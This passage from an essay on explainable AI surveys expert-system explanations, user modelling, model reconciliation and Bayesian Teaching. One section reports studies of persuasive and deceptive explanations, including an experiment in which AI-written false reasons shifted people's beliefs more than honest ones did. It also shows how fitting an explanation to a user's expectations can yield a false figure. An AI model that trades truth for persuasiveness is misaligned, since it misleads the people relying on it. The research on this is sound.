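In a 1995 experiment, the management researchers Richard Ye and Paul Johnson gave auditors advice from a simulated expert system, along with three kinds of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, an account of its strategy, and a justification of its rules. Justifications did the most to make the auditors accept the advice, as Swartout would have predicted. But acceptance is a poor measure of understanding, and the auditors might have accepted bad advice just as readily if it had been well justified.

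Roberto Confalonieri and his colleagues tested understanding more directly, using neural networks. They started with Trepan, a 1990s algorithm that approximates a network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. Trepan chooses each question for how well it separates the cases. The new version, Trepan Reloaded, also uses an ontology, a formal map of a subject's concepts and how they relate. It favors questions about more general concepts, on the theory that people find these easier to understand.

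The researchers compared the two kinds of tree in finance and medicine. Participants used the trees to answer questions, and the researchers measured their speed, accuracy and confidence, and how understandable they found the trees. People did better with the trees built using an ontology, and a later study with four different tasks had the same result. The ontology-based trees imitated the original networks almost as accurately as the ordinary trees did.

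These are good results, but they concern only part of what MYCIN lacked. An ontology of this kind records that one concept is more general than another, which Clancey called structure, but not why a given answer should lead to a given decision. A tree can contain clear questions about a patient's heart without indicating why chest pain matters. The experiments therefore show that organising an explanation around familiar concepts helps people use it, but they do not test whether supplying the reasons behind a decision helps. Swartout's central claim still rests mostly on example and argument.

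### A court on formulas and steps

European judges have since reached part of Clancey's conclusion by applying data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. EU law gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency resisted providing it, partly by citing trade secrets, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

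In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process would be concise and intelligible enough. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

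The second answer the court found insufficient is essentially a rule trace. The court objected that such a description is too long and too hard to follow, whereas Clancey objected that even a short, readable one leaves out the reasons. The judgment does not clearly require those reasons. It suggests that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. MYCIN could have met that standard with its tetracycline rule by stating that it would have allowed the drug if the child had been eight. That statement is short, true and easy to understand, but it leaves out the drug's effect on teeth, which is the reason for the rule.

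## What does a model of the user add, and what does it risk?

A program that stores the reasons behind its rules must still choose which reasons to give. XPLAIN could justify a lower dose of digitalis with several causal facts, but a selection that suits a cardiologist would confuse her patient. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that a program serving both can choose well only if it represents what each knows and wants.

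### The argument for user models

Their argument has four steps:

1. Every explanation assumes something about what its reader knows. A program without a user model makes such assumptions too, because its developer built them in.
2. The users of many systems differ in their knowledge and goals.
3. Any fixed set of assumptions will therefore be wrong for many users, who will get poor explanations.
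4. So a system that is to explain itself well to all its users needs an explicit model of each one.

Kass and Finin limited this conclusion in two ways. First, a program can explain without a user model, since on Achinstein's theory explaining depends on what the speaker intends, but a user model helps it explain well. Second, if all the users are alike, the developer can build in the right assumptions once. The digitalis program, for example, would need no user model if only cardiologists read its screen.

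The last step of the argument is the weakest, because even if users need different explanations, the program doesn't have to be the one that adapts. A cardiologist can skip a paragraph about what calcium does, and a patient can click for more. Kass and Finin considered giving everyone the novice's version, and conceded that an expert would probably understand it but might skip parts because of its length. That would take some of the expert's time, but too short an explanation would leave the novice with nothing. A thorough explanation with clear headings is therefore a serious alternative to a user model.

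### What makes an explanation good

Kass and Finin proposed three criteria for a good explanation. They judged an explanation by its expected effect, so a good one is still good even if the listener is daydreaming.

An explanation should be relevant to the user's wider goals as well as to the question. For example, a patient who asks why his dose is low also wants to know whether to take tonight's tablet. The explanation should also be easy to understand, which means short, well organised and in familiar terms. The right form depends on the reader too. Cécile Paris, who later worked on the Explainable Expert System, compared encyclopedias and found that entries for children tended to describe how an object works, while those for adults tended to describe its parts and properties.

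The remaining criterion is that a justification should be convincing. This depends partly on whether the argument is sound and partly on whether the user accepts its premises and style of reasoning. Some people find an analogy more convincing than a proof. Kass and Finin distinguished explaining, which is intended to make the hearer know something, from justifying, which is intended only to make the hearer believe it. A user can accept an unsound argument, and much of the later worry about user models concerns this possibility.

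### What a user model can contain

The simplest user model assigns people to types, such as novice and expert. It needs little information about the user, since a single question may be enough to tell a patient from a physician, but it treats all patients alike.

Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe used a finer scale. Their method filters the causal chain behind a conclusion by the user's expertise and by how much detail the user wants. In one such chain, high calcium changes how heart cells fire, which causes stray beats, which can turn into a lethal rhythm. The explanation can omit the obvious links for an expert and the cell physiology for a patient, unless they ask for more detail. But a single level of expertise implies that anyone who understands a hard link also understands the easier ones, whereas a chemist with heart disease may know a lot about calcium and nothing about heart rhythms.

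An overlay model can represent the chemist. It is a copy of the program's map of the subject, with a mark on each part that the person knows. But it can represent only true beliefs, because everything on the map comes from the program's knowledge. The patient who thinks a low dose means he is recovering has a false belief as well as a gap in his knowledge. The program needs a model that can represent misconceptions to correct him, and one that represents goals and plans to infer why he is asking.

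### Eavesdropping on an investor

The more a user model contains, the harder it is to fill in. Kass and Finin thought that writing detailed models in advance could take longer than building the knowledge base. Questioning users was slow, and people are often wrong about what they know. Their program, the General User Model Acquisition Component (GUMAC), instead inferred the user's beliefs by "eavesdropping" on the conversation in which the user got advice. They developed its rules after studying transcripts of a Philadelphia radio show on which callers asked about money.

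Several of the rules rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, on which cooperative speakers try to be truthful and relevant and to provide as much information as necessary. The direct statement rule is the simplest. If a cooperative user $U$ tells the system $S$ that $P$, then $U$ believes $P$:

$$\text{coop}(U) \land \text{tell}(U, S, P) \rightarrow \text{bel}(U, P)$$

GUMAC then breaks $P$ into its parts. A user who mentions a Treasury bill at 7½% presumably knows what a Treasury bill is and that it pays interest.

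The relevancy rule adds the system's current goal $G$, such as finding out the user's income:

$$\text{coop}(U) \land \text{tell}(U, S, P) \land \text{goal}(S, G) \rightarrow \text{bel}(U, \text{subgoal}(\text{tell}(U, S, P), G))$$

The user thinks that what he said helps to achieve $G$. If he answers a question about income by mentioning his property tax, GUMAC infers that he believes property tax is relevant to income. The program's knowledge base doesn't contain this link, so GUMAC can record a misconception that a pure overlay could not.

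Under a generalisation rule, a user who knows three kinds of a thing is assumed to know the category. The sufficiency rule applies when the user leaves out information the system needs. He may not know what the system is trying to find out, may not think the information relevant, may assume the system can do without it, or may be unable to provide it.

In Kass and Finin's example, two users with identical finances ask how to invest $10,000. The first lists a six-month certificate of deposit at 8%, a Treasury bill, some AT&T shares, a savings account and a checking account. When the system asks for his yearly income, he gives his salary, his wife's salary and the return on their investments. GUMAC infers from his three kinds of account that he knows what bank securities are, and from his answer about income that he knows how to calculate it. The second replies only that he earns $35,000, so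 the system has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and how much she earns.

Both users should buy growth stocks. The explanation for the first user starts with the choice of investment. He can accept high risk, which rules out debt securities, and property is doing badly, which leaves stocks. The explanation gives examples of debt securities, such as Treasury bills, because nothing in the conversation indicated that he knew the term. The explanation for the second user starts earlier, with his finances. He has no substantial loans and no dependents, so his household's income easily covers his obligations, and he doesn't need regular income from his investments. Kass and Finin suggested giving him the rest in pieces and checking at each step that he had understood.

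Kass and Finin wrote both explanations themselves, though the difference between them is sensible. GUMAC had no component for generating explanations, and they translated the users' sentences into its logical notation by hand. The example shows that the rules can build different models from different conversations, but it doesn't show that real investors would understand more. The second user may also have given only his own salary because the question was about "your yearly income". A tax accountant might have answered the same way, and GUMAC could have modeled him as a novice.

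Mastaglio (1990), in *A User Modelling Approach for Computer-Based Critiquing*, checked a program's inferences about its users' knowledge against real people. His program suggested improvements to Lisp code and built a model of each programmer. The models correlated favourably with questionnaires in which people learning Lisp assessed their own knowledge. But self-assessment is an uncertain standard. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices such as a zip lower after trying to explain how they work.

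### Twenty hours with SHERLOCK

The most impressive results for computer tutoring in this period came from SHERLOCK, which taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in the equipment used to maintain F-15 fighters. A much-repeated claim is that about 25 hours with it taught technicians as much as four years on the job.

Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes the field trial. Researchers gave 32 technicians an oral test of troubleshooting, paired those with similar results and randomly assigned one of each pair to the tutor. These 16 used it for an average of 20 hours over about three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training. The two groups had almost equal scores at the start, but afterwards the tutored group scored about 20 points higher. The tutored technicians had 28 months of experience on average, but did about as well as technicians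 with nine and a half years. Five or six months later, they still scored about 15 points higher than the untutored group.

The gain was large and lasting, but the comparison with years of experience partly reflects how slowly people learned on the job. Parker notes that the repair shops gave hard problems to their most experienced staff to keep the aircraft flying. The tutor gave beginners practice they would otherwise have waited years for.

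Very little of the gain can have come from a user model. All students got the same 34 problems in the same order, regardless of their strengths and weaknesses. The hints depended on what students were doing when they asked for help, and students chose how explicit the hints were, from a recap of their own steps to detailed instructions. Parker writes that the program's diagnosis of students was not robust enough to choose the right hint for them. She credits the results to realistic practice with support.

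The developers intended the next version to model students better. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports a trial of that version with 41 less experienced technicians, 18 of whom used the tutor. Gott compared them with 13 masters, who averaged more than ten years' experience. The last two tests were on an unfamiliar piece of equipment nicknamed Frankenstation.

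| Test | Ordinary training | SHERLOCK 2 | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oral test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Second oral test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Oral test on Frankenstation | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test on Frankenstation | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored group outscored the ordinary trainees by 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations. Gott cites an average of 0.30 for new science and mathematics curricula in American schools. The results on Frankenstation suggest that the technicians had learned more than procedures for one machine. But the trial compared the whole tutor with ordinary training, so it can't show what the improved student model contributed. Measuring that would require running the same tutor with the model switched off.

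### Explaining hints to students

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has come closer to testing tailored explanations. Its tutoring program teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. The program tracks how a student uses its tools and predicts whether the student will learn a lot or a little. If it predicts little learning, it displays a hint, such as a suggestion to use the reset button less often.

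Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, added pages explaining why a student had received a hint and how the program had arrived at its prediction. Of the 47 students who got hints, 30 could open these pages and 24 did. Those 24 trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than the 17 students without explanations did, but they did not clearly learn more. Between the first test and the last, they gained an average of 49% of the marks still available to them, against 45% for the 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

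The researchers also measured 11 traits and abilities. Students with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy mental effort, spent less time on the explanations. Good readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers tended to find them more confusing. With explanations, less conscientious students seemed to learn more and conscientious students seemed to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints with or without an explanation, while others need a reason.

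The result on conscientiousness is fragile. It came from one of 11 tests for effects on learning, and its p-value was 0.035. If none of the traits had mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still have been about 43%.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, acted on these findings. They recruited students who were low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. For 16 of them, the explanations appeared only on request, as before. For the other 20, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and if they closed it within 27 seconds, they saw a prompt to keep reading. This second group spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds in the first group. They also gained 70% of the available marks,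 compared with 20%.

Most of the effect probably came from opening the page automatically, since seven of the ten students who saw the box dismissed it. The difference in learning is very large for such a small change to a screen, and the experiment needs repeating because it had so few students. It also doesn't establish a benefit of personalisation, because Bahel and colleagues included no students who were high in either trait, and the new design might have helped everyone. In that case the program would need a better default, not a user model. To support personalisation, an experiment has to show that the version for one kind of student is worse for another.

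Bahel and colleagues describe a few other trials of tailored explanations. In one, patients with a speech impairment preferred a less detailed account of a simulated AI system, while their clinicians preferred a more detailed one. A system could have satisfied both groups by knowing only which one a user belonged to. Hostetter and colleagues gave probability students a one-sentence reason for following a tutor's suggestion, with different wording for those who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly. This improved learning, and it is better evidence for a user model because the content of the explanation changed. In an older experiment that Conati and colleagues cite, Tintarev and Masthoff had a recommender mention only the features that interested each user. People were more satisfied with the explanations but no more satisfied with the recommendations.

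### Errors, effort and privacy

A wrong user model can do more harm than none. If the program mistakes a patient for a nurse, it leaves out what a nurse already knows, and the patient can't tell that anything is missing. The prediction behind Conati's hints is also a user model, and in an earlier evaluation it classified about 84% of students correctly. For the other students, a clear explanation of a hint would justify a mistaken judgement of the student.

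Kass and Finin replied that GUMAC's conclusions are defaults, which the program should give up when it meets contrary evidence. But the program gets such evidence only if the user says something revealing, and people who are lost often say nothing. Another remedy is to show users the model and let them correct it. Conati and colleagues cite an algebra tutor that helped students by displaying its assessment of them. They also mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment, perhaps because they doubted their own judgement.

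User models also take effort. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, wanted user models to control the type, amount and order of information, but found that even a typical user was often hard to model. They also pointed out that engineers who use an expert system may later have to defend its decisions at a formal review. An explanation that suits an engineer would not suit that wider audience. Bahel and colleagues found that requiring low scores on both traits ruled out about 70% of potential participants, so their work on the new design could help fewer than a third of the students.

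A model of the user also puts privacy at risk. To tailor an explanation to a patient, a hospital's program might have to store what he misunderstands about his own illness. Both Vancouver studies discuss future software that would detect personality traits or mental abilities from a person's clicks and eye movements. This would spare people a questionnaire, but a patient who asked about his tablets might then have his personality assessed without knowing it. A program can avoid some of these risks by recording only what the current conversation requires and deleting it afterwards, but it would then have to rebuild its model of each returning patient from scratch.

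### Fitting an explanation to someone's beliefs

Even if a user model is accurate, needs few resources and has the user's consent, it gives the program good information about what the user will find convincing, which may not be what is true.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive one gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. Herman uses "persuasive" broadly, so simplifying an explanation to help people follow it counts even if nobody intends to deceive.

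The danger comes from how researchers measure success. People understand and trust a model more readily if it matches their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in tests on people because it resembles their mistake. Researchers then publish the methods that score best, and others copy them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, repeats Herman's warning and recommends that systems offer more detailed and complete descriptions, even if people find them somewhat harder to interpret.

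One of Herman's own proposals makes the conflict easy to see. It adds a term to the quantity that a program minimises when it constructs an explanation:

$$C \sum_i \left(y_i^{\text{user}} - \hat{y}_i^{\text{expl}}\right)^2$$

For each case $i$, $y_i^{\text{user}}$ is what the user expects, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{expl}}$ is what the explanation implies. The number $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The term therefore penalises explanations that contradict the user, and the penalty is greatest for users who trust their own judgement most.

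Swartout's first digitalis program multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was high. If a cardiologist expects 0.5, and the program gives fidelity the same kind of squared penalty, the best value $e$ for the explanation to report is the one that minimises

$$(0.75 - e)^2 + C(0.5 - e)^2$$

With $C = 0$, the answer is 0.75, which is true. With $C = 1$, it is 0.625, which neither the program nor the cardiologist uses. She would find this explanation more agreeable, but she would be wrong about her patient's dose. Herman wrote the term down so that researchers could control a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden, and one way to control it is to set $C$ to zero.

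A system can also easily persuade people without a user model. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, review findings that people prefer a simple explanation even when a more complicated one is more probable, and that merely explaining a claim makes it seem more likely to be true. They ask whether a system should exploit these weaknesses or protect people from them.

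In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much false explanations can change what people believe. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason for the verdict. About half of the feedback was deceptive. The language model GPT-3 wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected them for quality.

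Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than false verdicts alone did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did. Neither doing well on a test of reflective thinking nor trusting AI less reliably protected people from being misled. Explanations that did not logically support their verdicts were less convincing, so participants did not simply accept whatever they read.

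The comparison with honest explanations needs some care, because an honest explanation often confirms what a person already thinks, and someone who has rated a true statement 5 can't rate it any higher. One of the published examples also appears to have its labels reversed. Danry and colleagues list the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and classify the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are bright orange. One such item would not overturn the results, and it does not affect the results for headlines.

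This experiment shows that a plausible reason can mislead people even when the program knows nothing about them. It does not show that user models make deception worse, because everyone who received an explanation of a given verdict saw the same text. But a program that also knew which premises each reader accepted would have a further advantage in misleading them, which a dishonest operator could exploit.

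### Faithful first, tailored second

The usual reply is that the program should first produce the most faithful account it can, without regard to the user, and then adapt it, as Herman also proposed. For example, it might start with a decision tree 40 questions deep that closely imitates the original model, then cut it to 10 questions deep for a human reader. Developers could check the first step automatically and keep experiments on people for the second.

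Cutting the tree can still make it less faithful, so the separation alone does not protect the user. However, it keeps the full version, so anyone can check what the short one lost. A stricter rule would let the user model affect only which true statements the program selects and how it words them. Under that rule, the program could report to the cardiologist that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 and describe this to the patient as a moderate reduction, but it could not give either of them the false figure of 0.625.

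True statements can mislead, and Danry and colleagues note that deceptive explanations often work by connecting correct facts in misleading ways. If the program lowered the dose because of both high calcium and low potassium, mentioning only the calcium would be true, but the cardiologist might correct the calcium and expect the dose to return to normal. A program that selects facts therefore has to check what the user is likely to conclude from them, which takes a better user model than choosing familiar words does.

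Herman proposed the separation as a direction for research but did not test it. The experiment by Bahel and colleagues comes closest to testing it, because it changed only how students came to see the explanations, not their content. Students learned more, and the explanations lost no fidelity. But the program did not tailor its facts or wording to individual students, and the researchers did not measure whether students who read more of the explanations were better at noticing a mistaken hint.

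## How can a program work out what a user needs to be told?

A program can choose which true statements to give someone by comparing what it has stored with what that person probably already accepts. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University turned this comparison into a search problem called model reconciliation. The group works on planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier planning programs justified their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task even when the user's model was quite different.

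### Why the robot tucks in its arm

Their main example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. A user who wants it to carry a block across a room expects it to pick up the block, move, and put the block down. The robot's plan also includes tucking in its arm, which looks to the user like a waste of time.

The program has a model of the task, which lists the starting situation, the goal and, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what it changes. It also has an estimate of the user's model. It searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the robot's plan the best one available in that model. For Fetch, the program only needs to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm. She also doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso,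 but the plan makes sense to her without either fact.

After such a short explanation, the plan can look wrong again later. If she learns that the robot must lower its torso before moving, she will see no step that lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, with enough detail that no further correction can invalidate it. Here, it would add that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

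Neither version mentions falling over. The program's model includes the fact that moving requires a tucked arm but not the reason for it, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the effect on children's teeth. Model reconciliation can identify something the user doesn't know only if the program's model contains it.

### One dose, three people

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, put the problem into a logical form that works for any decision, not just plans. Let $K_P$ be the program's knowledge base, $K_U$ its estimate of what the user accepts, and $\varphi$ the decision. The symbol $\models$ means "logically entails". The user has something to learn when

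$$K_P \models \varphi \quad \text{but} \quad K_U \not\models \varphi$$

The program then looks for the smallest set $E$ of its own statements that closes the gap:

$$K_U \cup E \models \varphi$$

A much simplified version of the digitalis program shows how this works. Everyone accepts two facts, that the patient's calcium is high ($c$) and that he takes digitalis ($d$). The program also has three rules, similar to the causal facts in Swartout's XPLAIN:

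- $R_1$: high calcium makes the heart more excitable ($c \rightarrow e$).
- $R_2$: a more excitable heart under digitalis is at risk of fibrillation ($e \land d \rightarrow f$).
- $R_3$: a risk of fibrillation calls for a lower dose ($f \rightarrow l$).

The program derives $e$ from $c$ and $R_1$, then $f$ from $e$, $d$ and $R_2$, and finally $l$, the lower dose, from $f$ and $R_3$. Suppose three people ask why the dose is lower.

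| Recipient | Accepts, besides $c$ and $d$ | Program adds | Program withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin doctor | $R_2$, $R_3$ | $R_1$ | nothing |
| Student | $R_3$ | $R_1$, $R_2$ | nothing |
| Patient | "my heart is no more excitable than usual" ($\neg e$) | $R_1$, $R_2$, $R_3$ | $\neg e$ |

The skin doctor can infer a lower dose from an excitable heart, but can't infer an excitable heart from high calcium, so she only needs to be told that high calcium makes the heart more excitable. The student needs both $R_1$ and $R_2$, because with $R_1$ alone he could derive $e$ but not $f$, and with $R_2$ alone he couldn't derive $e$.

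The patient knows none of the rules. He has also taken the low dose as a sign that he is recovering, and concluded that his heart has calmed down. If the program simply adds $R_1$ to his beliefs, they contradict each other, since $c$ and $R_1$ entail $e$ and he believes $\neg e$. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including the lower dose, so a careless program would stop there and count the dose as explained. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, therefore include a step that removes conflicting beliefs from the user's side:

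$$(K_U \cup E) \setminus F \models \varphi$$

where $F$ is a set of the user's beliefs whose removal makes the rest consistent. For the patient, $F$ contains $\neg e$ and $E$ contains all three rules. In plain English, the program might display: "Your heart has not calmed down. Your high calcium makes it more excitable, and with digitalis that can cause a dangerous rhythm, so you need a smaller dose."

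He could also restore consistency by deciding that the blood test was wrong and his calcium is normal. The algorithm by Vasileiou and colleagues rules this out because it removes only beliefs that the program does not share, but a real patient can reject any belief.

A cardiologist who knows all three rules but has not seen the blood test lacks only $c$, so the smallest explanation is the five words on her screen.

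Real dosing is much more complicated, since excitability comes in degrees, and potassium and kidney function matter too. The logical form also shares the flagpole problem with Hempel's account, because entailment does not distinguish causes from effects. If the program also had a rule that only patients with high calcium get the lower dose, it could "explain" the high calcium by citing the lower dose.

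A program that prefers the smallest explanation may also choose a shallow one. Suppose a programmer adds the shortcut "if calcium is high and the patient takes digitalis, lower the dose". For the student, this one rule is smaller than $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, so the program will choose it, and he will learn nothing about the heart. Clancey's complaint about shallow rules applies here too, and the search makes the problem worse by favoring them. There may also be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some of these more than others, even though they were equivalent in theory.

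### Searching for the smallest explanation

With three rules, a program can simply try every combination. With thousands it needs a better method, and the algorithm by Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh works by finding out which statements it can't do without:

1. Start with the guess that the user needs no new statements.
2. Check whether the user's knowledge, together with the guess, entails the decision. If it does, stop.
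3. If not, find a group of statements such that the decision remains out of reach as long as the program withholds all of them. Any successful explanation must contain at least one member of this group.
4. Make the next guess the smallest set that includes at least one statement from every group found so far, and return to step 2.

For the student, the empty guess fails, and the program might find that it must tell the student $R_1$. The guess $\{R_1\}$ also fails, and the program finds that it must include $R_2$ too. The guess $\{R_1, R_2\}$ succeeds. It must be the smallest explanation, because each guess is the smallest that meets all the requirements found so far.

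The problem remains hard even with this method. Deciding whether an explanation of at most $k$ statements exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The program must search through sets of statements and, for each set, search for a situation in which all the statements are true and the decision is still false. Most researchers believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, which are already hard. Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that a different task, explaining a set of observations, is also computationally hard.

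These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Vasileiou and colleagues took planning and logic problems from competitions, deleted parts of each to represent an ignorant user, and used the algorithm to find what was missing. It usually finished in seconds or a few minutes, but ran past the 25-minute limit on three problems. It was up to a hundred times faster than the Arizona group's program when the two models differed a lot.

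Length may be a bigger obstacle than speed. In one of the logic problems, the smallest possible explanation contained 708 statements, more than anyone would read.

### Robots and commanders

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a sequel to the paper of the same name. They simulated a search of a damaged building, in which the robot inside had an accurate map and the commander outside had an old one that didn't show the latest rubble.

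In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The researchers asked all of them to make sure the commander could see that each route was correct and the best available, and asked ten of them to use as little information as possible too. Most of those ten participants' explanations were the minimal kind that the algorithm produces, while the other twelve participants mostly marked every difference between the maps. So people can produce minimal explanations, but they don't seem to do so unprompted, at least when there are few differences to mark and no hurry. Participants were surer that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added comments, and some compared the route with particular alternatives the commander might have in mind.

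In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were mostly right. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that judged the same routes without access to explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The researchers also knew exactly which map each commander had because they had supplied it, whereas a hospital's program would have to guess what its user knows.

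The commanders also exposed the theory's assumption that the user can work out the best plan from her model as well as the program can. Even when the robot's route was already the best one on the commander's own map, so that there was nothing to reconcile, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, but it is also hard to see at a glance that no shorter route exists.

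A robot can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects. In the same study, the routes that looked best on the old map took the robot 16 units on average, compared with 5.5 for its own best routes. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the possible harm. A program that gave the patient his usual dose of digitalis would not have to explain itself either, but the dose might kill him.

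### Choosing an explanation without logic

Bayesian Teaching, which Patrick Shafto and his colleagues at Rutgers University applied to XAI, also chooses explanations by reasoning about the recipient, but it doesn't need rules or derivations. It comes from research on how teachers pick examples for their pupils. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give this formula:

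$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here $\Theta$ is the conclusion the user should reach, and $x$ is one of the available explanations. $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the chance that this learner reaches $\Theta$ after receiving $x$. $P(x)$ is any prior preference among explanations, such as a preference for short ones. The result, $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, is the probability with which the program should choose $x$.

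Suppose the digitalis program has a short explanation and a long one, and no prior preference between them. A novice has a 0.2 chance of understanding the dose from the short version and a 0.8 chance from the long one. The program therefore chooses the short version with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.2$$

and the long one with probability 0.8. An expert has a 0.9 chance with the short version and 0.6 with the long one, perhaps because she loses patience and skims. For her, the probabilities are

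$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.4$$

If the program follows the formula literally, it gives the novice the worse explanation one time in five. Yang and colleagues also allow the program to choose the most probable explanation, which is surely what a hospital would want. The novice then always gets the long version and the expert the short one.

The calculation needs only four probabilities and no facts about calcium. The probabilities might come from a neural network or from trying both explanations on a few hundred people. A program can therefore reason about its user without symbolic inference. But somebody still has to write the two explanations, because the formula only selects from existing ones. Model reconciliation, by contrast, can assemble a new explanation for a combination of gaps that nobody foresaw.

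Yang and colleagues argue, much as Kass and Finin did, that every XAI method has a learner model, whether or not its designers intended one. In LIME, for example, the learner is in effect someone who adds up weighted features. In their own framework, an explanation's success depends on who receives it, but the program does all the explaining and the learner is a passive recipient. They suggest how one might extend the framework to users who ask questions.

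### What Bayesian Teaching did for people

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues tested the method on an AI system that classifies photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one the AI had chosen. A control group of 76 people saw no explanation. Another 66 saw four example photographs that the method had selected, along with saliency maps. The learner model was a neural network similar to the one being explained.

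| Correct predictions of the AI's choice | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photographs the AI got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Photographs the AI got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without explanations, people assumed the AI's answers would match their own. This made them good at predicting its correct answers and bad at predicting its mistakes. Explanations weakened this assumption, so people predicted more of the mistakes but also doubted more of the correct answers.

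The overall gain depends on the share of photographs that the AI misclassified. Here it was two thirds, far more than anyone would tolerate from a working system. If the percentages in the table held for a system that is right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower people's overall success from about 80% to about 75%. They would raise it only if the system were right less than about 64% of the time. Helping people anticipate mistakes may still be worth the loss if mistakes are dangerous.

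Within the explanation, examples that the method selected as helpful worked better than random ones when the AI was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Instead, the maps helped people anticipate mistakes. These maps are mathematically equivalent to an existing kind of feature attribution, which researchers had developed without an explicit model of a learner.

In a smaller study, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), seven trainee radiologists and a medical student predicted the diagnoses of an AI system that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. For each X-ray, the method drew 10,000 random sets of four earlier cases, each set containing two correct diagnoses and two mistakes. It then picked a set that would lead a copy of the AI, trained on those four cases alone, to the same diagnosis as the original. After studying the four cases and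 their saliency maps, the participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis for six out of eight X-rays on average, compared with the four expected from guessing. The study had only eight participants and no comparison group that made predictions without explanations.

Each study used one learner model for everyone, so neither tested whether it helps to distinguish a novice from an expert. That would require a separate learner model for each kind of user, and good probabilities take a lot of work to collect. A language model might supply them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) included a test based on an experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in a control condition. Of 14 AI models standing in for the learners, eight ranked the three conditions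 in the same order as the human results. There are only six possible orders, so about two or three matches would be expected by chance. The result is promising, but it concerns the average person, not someone like the patient with a false belief about his heart.

### Finding out by arguing

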